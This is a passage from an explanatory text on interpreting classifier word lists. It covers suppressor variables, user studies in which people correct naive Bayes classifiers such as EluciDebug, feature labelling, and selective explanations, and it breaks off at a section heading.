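Some features have large weights even though they are equally common in every class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain how this happens with an example from brain recordings. One sensor, x₁, picks up the brain signal s that the researcher wants, mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor, x₂, picks up only the disturbance:

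x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second sensor's reading from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best linear model gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size, but the second sensor records none of the brain signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

Words can play the same role. Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are equally large, and that 50 per cent of hockey messages and 5 per cent of baseball messages mention a trophy, always as a "cup". In each folder, 20 per cent of messages also mention a cup of coffee, regardless of whether they mention a trophy. "Coffee" therefore says nothing about the sport. But the count of "cup" is the number of trophies plus the number of coffees, and subtracting the count of "coffee" leaves the trophies. The best logistic regression model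 is:

log-odds of hockey = −0.64 + 2.94 × count(cup) − 2.94 × count(coffee)

If a message contains "cup" once and doesn't contain "coffee", the odds of hockey are 10 to 1. If it contains each word once, the two contributions cancel out and the odds of hockey are 0.53 to 1, so the message goes to the baseball folder. A model without "coffee" would give both messages the same odds, 2.2 to 1 in favour of hockey.

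The explanation of the second message lists "cup" at +2.94 and "coffee" at −2.94. Both figures are exact, but a reader would probably conclude that baseball fans write more about coffee. The method that removes words until the label changes has the same weakness. Removing "coffee" moves the message from the baseball folder to the hockey folder, so the method gives "coffee" as the entire explanation for the original label.

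A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. Haufe and colleagues constructed a second example with two features and two classes. The first feature had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two had a correlation of 0.92 and gave the second feature twice the weight of the first. They chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example doesn't show how common it is.

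Naive Bayes avoids the problem because it calculates each word's weight separately. If the messages in the two folders are equally long on average, "coffee" gets a weight of zero. Its information gain is also zero, so a program that selected words by that measure would drop it. But the resulting classifier is worse, because it would count "cup" as evidence for hockey even when "coffee" was there, and would put the message about coffee in the hockey folder.

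#### Suppressors in newer explanation methods

More elaborate explanation methods don't remove the difficulty. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) reports that LIME, Shapley values and several other popular methods can all assign importance to suppressors. Models with few features can also contain suppressors. Researchers often test an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and checking whether the model gets worse. Suppressors pass this test because removing them does make the model worse.

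*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which misreading a suppressor could do harm. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. The best model then subtracts 0.16 from the log-odds of diabetes for every gram of carbohydrate. If 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, a patient with a reading of 125 after eating 20 grams has about a 96 per cent probability of diabetes. The same reading after 100 grams makes diabetes very unlikely, because the breakfast accounts for the high glucose.

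An explanation would therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which accurately describes the model. Someone who took it as a fact about health might conclude that a large breakfast prevents the disease. Martin and Haufe argue that data alone can't rule out this conclusion. We reject it because we already know that breakfast raises glucose and does not cure diabetes.

In 2013, Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models that converts the weights into measures of how closely each feature varies with the model's output. In the hockey example, "coffee" would get zero because it is equally common whether the output is high or low. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to single predictions by nonlinear models. Their method reduced the importance wrongly given to suppressors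 on a set of test problems.

The converted figures show which words are associated with the class, but they no longer add up to the prediction. A reader who saw "coffee" at zero couldn't work out why a message containing "cup" went to the baseball folder. Martin and Haufe add that looking at each feature separately misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if reviewers write "not good" as often as "not bad", "not" by itself doesn't indicate whether a review is positive.

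### Words chosen by people and by computers

Despite the odd words in these examples, Hutton, Liu and Martin (2012) found in *Crowdsourcing Evaluations of Classifier Interpretability* that people did not prefer human-selected words to machine-selected ones. They asked online workers to choose a category for a text and highlight the words that best supported it. Workers then compared these words with a classifier's selections and said which they preferred. In one collection of texts, the two kinds of selection were almost indistinguishable, and workers had no significant preference. In the other, they were slightly easier to tell apart, and workers preferred the classifier's by a small but statistically significant margin.

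This is good evidence that a machine-selected list can look as reasonable as a person's. It doesn't show that either list contains the person's full reasons, because the workers could answer only by highlighting words. When Kulesza and colleagues let people answer freely, they mostly talked about other things. A word can also look reasonable without being good evidence. The language model in the study by Qu and colleagues could predict which words people would find intuitive without any information about how the classifiers weighted them.

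Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues asked readers to highlight passages of any length that showed whether a French newspaper article was news or opinion. Over ten articles, readers highlighted fewer but longer passages than those in explanations of language models trained for the same task. This agrees with the earlier study, in which participants mentioned several words together more than twice as often as single words.

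### The case for listing strange words

A designer might react to all this by removing odd words from the explanation, or by replacing them with sensible ones. For the classifier that relied on "Posting", a list headed by "God" and "church" would look much better. It would also be false, and it would hide the one fact about the classifier that its users most needed to know. If a list is meant to describe the model, a strange word belongs on it whenever the model relied on that word. (A designer can instead let people choose the features, which raises different questions.)

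Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can use such words to choose between classifiers. They showed online workers explanations from the original and cleaned newsgroup classifiers, with six words for each of six posts, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier with every explanation method tested. If they had relied on accuracy on held-out posts, they would have picked the original classifier, which was the wrong choice.

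In a follow-up, workers marked words that the original classifier should stop using, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of work in total, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not all of it.

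These results make a strong case for accurate lists, but the workers succeeded by judging words on their meaning. That works for "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The same test would lead someone to delete "problems" from the review classifiers, which would make them less accurate, and "coffee" from the hockey classifier, which would then start sending messages about coffee to the hockey folder. A strange word is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but not enough reason to change it.

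Two checks help tell these cases apart. The first is to count how often the word occurs in each class, as in Qu and colleagues' pie charts. "Coffee" would be split evenly, which suggests a suppressor, while "Posting" and "problems" would be split unevenly. The second is to test the classifier with and without the word on texts from another source. Removing "Posting" should not reduce accuracy there, but removing "problems" still should if other customers write in the same way.

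Haufe and colleagues (2024) consider a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict who will do well, which could be discrimination, or to remove the effect of sex from other features so that its predictions don't depend on it. The list could show the same contribution in both cases, but deleting the attribute would help only in the first. In the second, it would bring back the influence that the model had removed.

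## Experiments in which people corrected a classifier through its word lists

The workers who marked "Posting" for deletion improved the newsgroup classifier only indirectly, because the researchers retrained it. In three studies published between 2009 and 2015, the Oregon State group let people correct a classifier themselves and immediately see how its predictions changed. Each study used a form of naive Bayes, which is easy to correct this way because every word has its own number to adjust.

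### One word among thousands

*Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) first reported the email study, and their longer article followed in 2011. Twenty-two students with no background in computer science worked in pairs, so that they would discuss their decisions aloud. Each pair had 40 minutes to file messages from the energy company Enron into five folders, such as "Resumes" and "Systems", in a way that would improve later filing. The classifier had learned from 20 messages per folder, and 50 more were in the inbox.

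Participants corrected the classifier by dragging its bars, one for each word in each folder. A bar's position showed the probability that a message in the folder would contain the word. The top of the scale was marked "Required" and the bottom "Forbidden". Someone who asked why a message would not go to the Systems folder saw two bars for every word, one for Systems and one for the folder the program had chosen. After each change, the program recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox and highlighted those that changed. It did not learn from messages that people dragged into a folder, which encouraged them to use the bars.

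Participants could choose from about 6,000 words according to the 2011 article, or about 16,000 according to the 2009 report. The researchers counted each point at which a participant got stuck as a "barrier". Pairs met an average of 29 barriers per session (range 7 to 66) and filed about 16 messages. The published averages and percentages work out to 322 barriers in total.

| Barrier | What the participant did not know | Number | Share |
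|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which word or message to change | 132 | 41.0% |
| Coordination | How a change would affect other predictions | 92 | 28.6% |
| Design | How to go about correcting the program | 46 | 14.3% |
| Use | Which way to move a bar, or how far | 41 | 12.7% |
| Understanding | Why the program responded as it did | 11 | 3.4% |

One pair looking for a word to adjust rejected "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" because each could also belong in another folder. In a questionnaire afterwards, 16 of the 22 participants mentioned difficulty working out which words were important. About a fifth of Selection barriers led straight to another one, and barriers were as common at the end of a session as at the beginning, so practice didn't seem to help. Participants had much less trouble moving a bar. Kulesza and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of novice programmers,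 who mostly struggled to use their tools and understand the results. The email program's only tool was a simple bar, but there were thousands of bars to choose from.

The arithmetic helps explain the Coordination barriers, because adjusting one word to fix one message changes the score of every message in the inbox. This version of naive Bayes counts absent words as well as present ones. Suppose a user drags "resume" from 0.1 to 0.9 in the Resumes folder. The odds that a message containing the word belongs there rise by a factor of 9. But the probability that a Resumes message lacks the word falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the odds for every message without it fall by a factor of 9.

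The researchers identified another cause, which they called the popularity effect. Some participants worked on one folder at a time. That folder soon had many more messages than the others, and the classifier began sending most of the remaining messages there. A few corrections sometimes moved dozens of messages to the wrong folder.

Participants most often wanted concrete advice about which word to change, how far to move it and what would happen next, which made up 42 per cent of their requests for information. Kulesza and colleagues considered using automatic feature selection to cut the display to a few hundred words, but warned that it would probably leave out informative words that are rare in the training messages, so people would also need a way to add their own.

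The study did not measure whether the corrections made the classifier more accurate. The participants had never worked at Enron and had to guess where its messages belonged, so the researchers did not expect their choices to match the original owners' folders. Participants rated their own success at a median of three out of five.

### AutoCoder's trial

Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy in their trial of AutoCoder. They recruited 74 people with no machine learning experience to label transcripts with the program's help. Each person used two of four versions, with a different transcript for each. Every version listed the most influential features behind each prediction, marked the predictions that had just changed, and let people add their own reasons by highlighting words or punctuation. The program turned these reasons into new features with high weights.

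| Version | Additional displays | Effect of people's reasons on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | Not significant |
| Logic | Absent features, and how many segments each feature affects | Not significant |
| Output | Confidence in each prediction, and the balance between labels | +18% on average |
| Combined | All of the above | Not significant |

To find the effect of people's reasons, the researchers compared two classifiers for each person. One learned only from the labels the person had corrected, and the other also used the person's reasons. In the Output version, adding the reasons changed F1 by between −33 and +204 per cent, relative to the classifier that used only labels. In the other three versions, many changes made the classifier worse overall.

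The Combined version did not help, even though it contained everything in the Output version. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that so many displays may have confused people into giving harmful corrections. The difference could also be partly due to chance. The researchers tested each version against its own label-only baseline, and a significant gain in one but not the other doesn't establish that the first was better.

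Significantly more participants rated the explanations of absent features unhelpful than would be expected if opinions had been evenly spread, and one called them "very confusing". Leaving these explanations out would give a less complete account of the prediction, because the model uses absent features. EluciDebug's designers later avoided this problem by using multinomial naive Bayes, which ignores absent words.

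The confidence and balance displays were more popular, but they had side effects. One participant used the confidence chart to choose a label when unsure, so the program was partly learning from its own guesses. Another saw how unbalanced the labels were and felt driven to make them equally common.

All four versions included the list of influential features, so the trial can't isolate the list's effect. Measuring it would require another version in which people could give reasons without seeing the program's reasons.

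### EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience, giving them half an hour to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Its folders contained five hockey messages and five baseball messages, and another 1,185 messages were unlabeled. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

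With the full program, people could see every word in the model, starting with the ten that had the highest information gain in the ten training messages. They could remove words, add new ones, and drag a bar to make a word more or less important to a folder. While they typed a new word, the program showed how many messages contained it. An undo button reversed any change to the words.

#### How a correction enters the model

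EluciDebug puts people's corrections into the smoothing term of naive Bayes. Kulesza and colleagues treat the one added to each count as a virtual occurrence of the word, and let the user change how many virtual occurrences there are:

P(w | class) = (virtual count of w + real count of w) / (all virtual counts + all real counts)

Suppose the model has ten words, which together occur 40 times in the hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball messages. "Playoffs" occurs three times in hockey and never in baseball. With one virtual occurrence per word added to each sport, its share is 4/50 in hockey and 1/50 in baseball, so it contributes +1.39 to the log-odds of hockey. A user who thinks the word should count for more drags its hockey bar upwards, which raises its virtual count in hockey from 1 to 6. Its hockey share becomes 9/55, and its contribution rises to +2.10.

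The extra five occurrences also increase the total for hockey from 50 to 55. Each of the other words now has a slightly smaller share of the hockey folder, and each of their occurrences contributes about 0.10 less towards hockey. This side effect is noticeable with ten words but would be negligible in a model with thousands.

A fixed virtual count would matter less as the user labelled more messages. If "playoffs" came to occur 30 times in the hockey folder, six virtual occurrences would have little effect. The program therefore keeps the ratio of virtual to real occurrences constant, and would raise the virtual count to 60. The correction then works like a permanent multiplier on the word's real count. The designers chose this because they held that a program should always honour the user's feedback, since people stop giving feedback to a system that appears to ignore it. The drawback is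 that a mistaken correction also persists unless the user notices and reverses it.

This method works only with models that store a count for each word. For other models, *LIMEADE* (2020) describes how to turn a correction into artificial training examples that represent the word, and then retrain the model on them.

#### What people changed, and how accurate the results were

People used the word controls heavily. On average, they removed 7.4 of the program's ten words, added 34.5 of their own, and removed 0.8 words that they had added themselves. They finished with about 36 words, of which the program had chosen fewer than three.

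| Average per person | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | Not possible |
| Words removed | 8.2 | Not possible |
| Changes to a word's importance | 18.3 | Not possible |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

We would expect these removals if many of the ten words were on the list by chance, which can easily happen with ten training messages. But the removals don't prove this, because people probably judged the words by meaning and may have removed some that were good evidence.

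With the selected words, the people who had explanations built better classifiers than the label-only group. But their classifiers could also gain words, whereas the label-only group's always used ten, which the program chose again after every label. Before the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues had found that increasing the number of automatically selected words from 10 to 50 did not raise the F1 score, so vocabulary size may not have mattered much in itself. Still, the ten-word limit clearly lowered the label-only group's scores by the end. When the researchers retrained that group's classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.94.

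The analysis using all words ignored word corrections. It trained both groups' classifiers on labels alone, so it compared people who had labelled 182 messages with people who had labelled 47. Its result is therefore not evidence against word corrections. For the same number of actions, the label-only group never did better. An action by someone with word controls improved F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points with the selected words, compared with 0.16 for the label-only group.

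Effort can also be measured by time, however. Both groups had the same half hour, and the most accurate classifiers came from labelling as many messages as possible and using all the words. Even for the people with word controls, a classifier trained on their labels without any of their work on the word list scored 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 they had reached with the list.

Word corrections therefore look most useful when there are few messages to label or when the explanation needs to be short. A classifier that uses a list of about 36 words edited by a person is almost as accurate here as one that uses a full vocabulary, and a reader can see the whole list. A program that offers word controls should probably also remind people to label messages, because three people in the group with word controls labelled none, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

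#### What people understood

After the main task, each participant read three short messages about swimming and tennis, and learned that a similar program had been trained on only those. They then had to say how the program would classify 12 new messages and why. The researchers scored only the reasons, because people could have guessed the topics.

| What determined the prediction | Explanations and word controls | Labels only | Maximum |
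|---|---|---|---|
| A word obviously related to the topic | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8 |
| A word with no obvious relation to the topic | 6.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| The number of messages on each topic | 1.8 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Total | 15.8 | 10.4 | 24 |

The total was 52 per cent higher for people who had used the explanations, and nearly three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious relation to the topic. But during the test these people also had a sheet showing the program's important words, as the screen had during the main task, while the other group had only the three messages. The scores show that people can use such a list to work out a classifier's reasons, including strange ones, but the test didn't measure how much they would have remembered without it.

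Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size. Most people in both groups got no points for it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. EluciDebug displayed folder sizes in every explanation, so showing people the prior is evidently not enough for them to understand it. The machine learning practitioners who used weights of evidence had similar trouble with the prior.

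People who understood the program better also tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The researchers calculated it across both groups together, and one group scored higher on both measures. That difference between the groups could produce a correlation like this even if understanding had no effect on accuracy.

The main limit of the experiment is that one group had both the explanations and the word controls, while the other had neither. The better classifiers could have come from seeing the explanations or from being able to name useful words, which a hockey fan could do without any explanation. An experiment would need to vary the two independently to separate their effects.

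### Explanations without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran such an experiment on the same newsgroups, also with naive Bayes. It is the closest thing to a replication of the EluciDebug study, although it was mainly about how people felt about the classifier. Each of 180 online workers reviewed 20 predictions. Half saw three highlighted words for each prediction, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three most useful words in each message and the sport they indicated.

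The researchers ran the experiment twice with different workers. The first classifier was trained on 16 messages and was 76.5 per cent accurate, while the second was trained on 200 and was 94.4 per cent accurate. Neither classifier changed during the session, so the workers' opinions couldn't depend on how well the classifier responded to them.

With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the program. Giving feedback had the opposite effects. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback fared worst. The two effects seem to have just added up, since explanations did not bother people significantly more when they couldn't give feedback, although the researchers had predicted they would. In their comments, people complained mainly about the classifier's poor quality, which the highlighted words made more obvious.

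Some of the frustration may have come from how the program chose those words. It ranked them by the difference between their probabilities in the two classes, which favours common words. A word that makes up 0.030 of hockey messages and 0.020 of baseball messages would rank above "stanley", with 0.008 and 0.001, even though "stanley" contributes about five times as much to the log-odds. The highlighted words could also include evidence for the other sport. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that this happened more with the weaker classifier and might explain part of people's reaction.

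With the better classifier, frustration was low whether or not people saw explanations. People who saw explanations felt they understood the classifier better. Those who had to name useful words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback. In both experiments, nearly everyone wanted to be able to give feedback.

Many people also misunderstood how the program learned. In the first experiment, 53 per cent of those who gave no feedback thought the classifier would correctly label a message it had previously got wrong. Some of them said it would learn from its mistakes, although they had not corrected any.

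After the sessions, the researchers applied the feedback to the classifiers, which produced the result most relevant to EluciDebug. For each word a person had named, the researchers raised its weight by 20 per cent for the chosen sport and lowered it by 20 per cent for the other.

| Accuracy | Before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 16 messages | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
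| Trained on 200 messages | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feedback about words helped slightly more than feedback about labels, and both helped much more when the classifier had little training data. People who had seen explanations gave no better feedback than people who hadn't, and the resulting accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in both experiments. This suggests that some of EluciDebug's advantage came from letting people name words rather than from explaining the predictions first.

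It doesn't settle the matter, because these workers had a simpler task. They picked words from the message in front of them and never saw the whole model or the results of their changes. EluciDebug's users could see which useful words were missing from the list and which useless ones were on it. An explanation is probably more valuable to someone repairing an existing list than to someone only naming good words.

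*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which correcting a model made people trust it less and think it less accurate. In the paper's own two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had to move the box if it was wrong. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether the classifier's mistakes came early or late. But finding a face takes no special knowledge, while someone correcting a word list has to judge evidence that may be much less clear.

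### Corrections that don't carry over to new texts

These experiments on hockey and baseball messages all began with little training data, except Smith-Renner and colleagues' second, in which corrections added almost nothing. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested corrections to classifiers trained on 400 film reviews. Their 25 participants had studied machine learning or built models. Each participant saw, one at a time, the 56 words and phrases with the highest information gain and decided whether the classifier should keep each one. To help them decide, the program showed the classifier's F1 score with and without that word or phrase, measured on 100 other reviews.

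Participants removed about 28 of the 56 features on average. Their choices happened to suit the 100 reviews on the screen, where the score rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so they would have thought they were improving the classifier. But on 2,500 reviews that had played no part in their decisions, the average score went from 0.774 to 0.763, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

About half of the participants' removals went against the scores. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues showed 100 online workers invented scores that sometimes contradicted common sense. According to one, for example, including "amazing" would make the classifier much worse. The strength of a word's positive or negative meaning influenced the workers' decisions about three times as much as its score did. The researchers also simulated various ways of making these decisions, with different datasets and learning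 algorithms, but none significantly improved the classifier's performance on new texts.

The two tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict EluciDebug's. A person's knowledge of which words matter is most valuable when the training data can't supply it, and EluciDebug's users started with ten messages and ten words. Most of their changes were additions. Wu and colleagues' participants could only remove words, and their classifiers had about 6,460 features in total, so removing 28 left nearly all of them. The classifiers were also random forests, which already choose among features as they learn.

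Showing people statistics from the training data can also cause the program to count the same evidence twice. For example, the name of a sender's street may be high on the list only because one person wrote three of the five hockey messages. A user who sees it there may accept it and raise its importance. The program then treats the adjustment as new information, even though the user only repeated what the program displayed.

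In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) describe this problem and propose a correction. They assume that a person's answer combines prior knowledge with what the program has just shown them, and they try to recover the prior knowledge. In their study, 48 participants judged how relevant words were to predicting a text's sentiment, and the correction made the resulting predictions more accurate.

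## Explanations built from features that people choose

In those experiments, the program selected the features and people then corrected its selection. People can also choose the features themselves. In feature labelling, instead of labelling whole messages, a person tells the learner that a feature indicates a class, for example that "goalie" indicates hockey. People can also choose which of the words a model used appear in its explanation.

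### Labelling features instead of texts

The main appeal of feature labelling is speed. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, timed eight people on five classification tasks. The program showed one word or short phrase at a time, and the person marked whether it was relevant to the task. Each judgment took 2.8 seconds on average, about a fifth of the 14.3 seconds it took to classify a document.

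People's judgments were also fairly good. For each task, the researchers took the 20 features with the highest information gain in the whole collection and mixed them with features that ranked much lower. People recognised 65 per cent of the top 20, whereas a ranking from 50 labelled documents recovered only 38 per cent. One participant often confused news about company earnings with news about acquisitions, but she missed only six of the 20 best features for recognising earnings reports. Another had not marked "ct" as relevant because she did not realise it stood for cents until she read the documents.

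Raghavan and colleagues then used these judgments to simulate a program that learns from one document at a time. After each new document, the program proposed ten features, and the simulated user accepted the ones that a real person had marked as relevant. The program multiplied the values of those features by ten, which made the classifier rely on them more. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

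| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and feature judgments | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Feature judgments helped in every task, but they took time. The program started with two documents and proposed up to 50 features while learning from the next five. At the average speeds, labelling seven documents and judging 50 features would take about four minutes, long enough to label 17 documents. In the first four tasks, a person who spent that time only labelling documents might therefore have done about as well.

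Hurricane Mitch was one subject in a collection of 67,111 news reports, and the classifier learned almost nothing about it even from 22 labelled documents, but a person can point out the word "Mitch" as a relevant feature. Attenberg, Melville and Provost (2010), in *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance*, argue similarly for labelling features when one class is so rare that the usual ways of finding examples fail. If one document in a thousand belongs to the class, finding ten examples at random means reading about 10,000 documents, which would take 40 hours at the speed that Raghavan and colleagues measured.

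### Features that people pick freely

The participants in that study could judge only the features the program proposed. A proposed list can remind people of useful words they would not have thought of, but it can contain only features the program already has. With little training data, many of the proposals may be there by chance.

In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) let people highlight anything in a text, including phrases, punctuation marks and combinations of non-adjacent words. If the program had no feature for what someone highlighted, the researchers added one. People could also choose useless or inconsistent features, so the researchers designed a classifier that they hoped would cope with poor choices.

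#### How the classifier uses people's features

Ordinary logistic regression fits one set of weights and applies it to every text. Locally weighted logistic regression fits a new set for each text it classifies, and gives more influence to the training texts that most resemble it. In the method that Wong and colleagues propose, people's feature labels help determine which training texts count as similar:

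1. The program gives each word in the new message a value, which is higher if the word occurs often in the message and lower if it occurs in many other texts. It then scales the values so that their squares add up to 1.
2. It calculates the distance between the new message and each training message. The distance is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common.
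3. It adjusts each distance using people's labels. For a hockey training message, it adds up the values of the words in the new message that people have labelled as hockey. It subtracts the values of those labelled as other classes, divided by the number of other classes. It then multiplies the distance by one minus the result.
4. It converts each adjusted distance into an influence, using the formula below. The setting k determines how quickly influence falls with distance.
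5. It fits a logistic regression in which each training message counts according to its influence, and uses this model to classify the new message.

influence = e^(−(adjusted distance)² / k²)

Suppose "goalie" has a value of 0.6 in a new message that is at a distance of 0.8 from both a hockey training message and a baseball one. Without feature labels, the two training messages have equal influence. If a person labels "goalie" as hockey, the distance to the hockey message falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, and the distance to the baseball message rises to 0.8 × (1 + 0.6) = 1.28. With k set to 1, the hockey message then has 4.6 times as much influence as the baseball one.

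The person's label brings the new message closer to every hockey training message, even those that don't contain "goalie". This is useful when there are only a few hockey messages, but it makes the prediction harder to explain. If no training message contained "goalie", the regression could not learn a weight for it. A list of contributions would then omit the word, even though the label had changed the prediction. A complete explanation would have to report the label's effect separately.

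#### What 43 people chose

Wong and colleagues tested the method with 43 people who had no background in machine learning, most of them students. Each person had twelve minutes to read 24 newsgroup posts, six on each of four topics (computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space), and to highlight features that would help a program recognise these topics. They chose 32 features each on average, or about eight per topic.

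| Type of feature | Example | Average per person | Information gain | Relatedness to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word already in the vocabulary | "sale" | 19.4 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| Phrase | "space shuttle" | 6.0 | 0.048 | 0.394 |
| Separate words | "cold" with "flu" | 4.1 | 0.011 | 0.359 |
| Feature with punctuation | "for sale" with "$" | 2.7 | 0.056 | 0.243 |
| Stop word the program had removed | "asking" | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.412 |

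About 40 per cent of the features were not already in the program's vocabulary. Phrases and features with punctuation had higher information gain on average than single words, so they were worth adding. Combinations of separate words had the lowest average gain, perhaps because few posts contain both words.

The researchers compared these choices with those of a simulated expert, which they call an oracle. For each topic, it selected the ten words with the highest information gain. Its words had an average gain of 0.078, compared with 0.035 for the participants' features. Ten of the 43 participants chose "sale", the oracle's top word for things for sale, but none chose "writes", its top word for medicine.

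The features people chose were more closely related to the topics than the oracle's were, with average scores of 0.308 and 0.231 respectively. The scores come from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense associations between words. More closely related features tended to have higher information gain, but relatedness accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation.

The oracle is an expert only in a narrow sense. It selects features with the same measure that programs use, but calculates it from the labels of every post in the collection, including the test posts. "Writes" probably ranks so high because newsgroup replies often introduce a quotation with a line such as "Smith writes:". If so, people in the medical group quoted each other more often, which would not help a classifier recognise a medical journal article. The lower information gain of people's features therefore doesn't mean that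 people chose worse reasons. Testing the classifiers on texts from another source would have made the comparison fairer.

#### How accurate the classifiers were

Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) published a longer account of the study, also called *End-User Feature Labeling*, which covers more classifiers and more text collections. The table gives F1 scores on the newsgroup posts after training on six posts per topic.

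| Classifier | No feature labels | Ten oracle labels per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Locally weighted logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.777 |
| Support vector machine | 0.635 | 0.749 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.643 | 0.817 |

People's labels helped less than the oracle's, with differences in F1 of up to about 10 per cent. All three classifiers still did significantly better with people's features than with no feature labels. The support vector machine's improvement was no longer significant when the researchers ignored the features that people had created and used only the labels on existing words. These improvements are averages, and in the 2011 results some participants' labels made the classifier worse, though for fewer people with the local method than with the support vector machine.

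Wong and colleagues had compared their method only with support vector machines, which it outperformed. Das and colleagues added a naive Bayes classifier, and it did best overall with people's labels. It gives a labelled word a higher starting count, much as EluciDebug does when a user makes a word more important. The correction becomes part of the word's own weight, so an ordinary list of contributions includes its effect, which makes this classifier easier to explain.

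Das and colleagues also tested methods that learn from unlabelled posts. One of these, a support vector machine, scored 0.809 with the oracle's labels, but with people's labels it did worse than a plain support vector machine that ignored feature labels. An extended version of the local method, which also used unlabelled posts, performed much better with people's labels. Most earlier studies had used only simulated labels, so they could not have detected this problem.

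Another report from Oregon State University, *End-user feature engineering in the presence of class imbalance*, examined features that people created while helping a program label transcripts. These features improved the F1 score modestly, but the poor ones added noise. Adjusting the learner to account for some labels being much more common than others helped somewhat. Better features helped most, so the researchers discussed how the interface could steer people away from poor ones.

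### Letting people choose what the explanation shows

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use people's choices to filter a model's explanations, whereas feature labelling changes the model itself. To test the idea, they trained BERT, a neural network that processes language, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They used only 200 examples so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85 per cent of the time. For each review, LIME picked the ten words that seemed to matter most to the prediction. The display highlighted words in blue if they counted towards a positive label and in red if they counted towards a negative one.

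To filter these words, the program first collects people's opinions about the words in ten sample reviews. A small logistic regression model then learns to predict which other words people would consider relevant. When the program explains a new review's classification, it greys out any of the ten words that this second model predicts people would consider irrelevant.

Lai and colleagues tried three ways of collecting the opinions. In the open-ended version, users write down the words they consider important in each sample review. In the critique-based version, they see the words the program has highlighted and agree or disagree with each one. In the panel version, the program uses the majority opinion of people who have already done the critique-based task, so the user doesn't have to do anything.

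#### The first experiment

The first experiment had 118 participants, split between the open-ended version, the critique-based version and ordinary explanations. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the program's prediction was wrong for half of them. Neither kind of filtering significantly changed how accurate people were or how often they followed wrong predictions. People who had given opinions found the task more mentally demanding, but also found the program more useful and felt they understood it better.

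Participants identified an average of 52 different relevant words in the critique-based version, but only 11 in the open-ended version. The ten words people wrote most often in the open-ended version were all positive, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing". With so little to learn from, the second model often greyed out "best" and "like". People therefore gave much more information when they reacted to a machine's list than when they started from nothing, although they could only comment on words the machine had highlighted.

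#### The experiment with a panel

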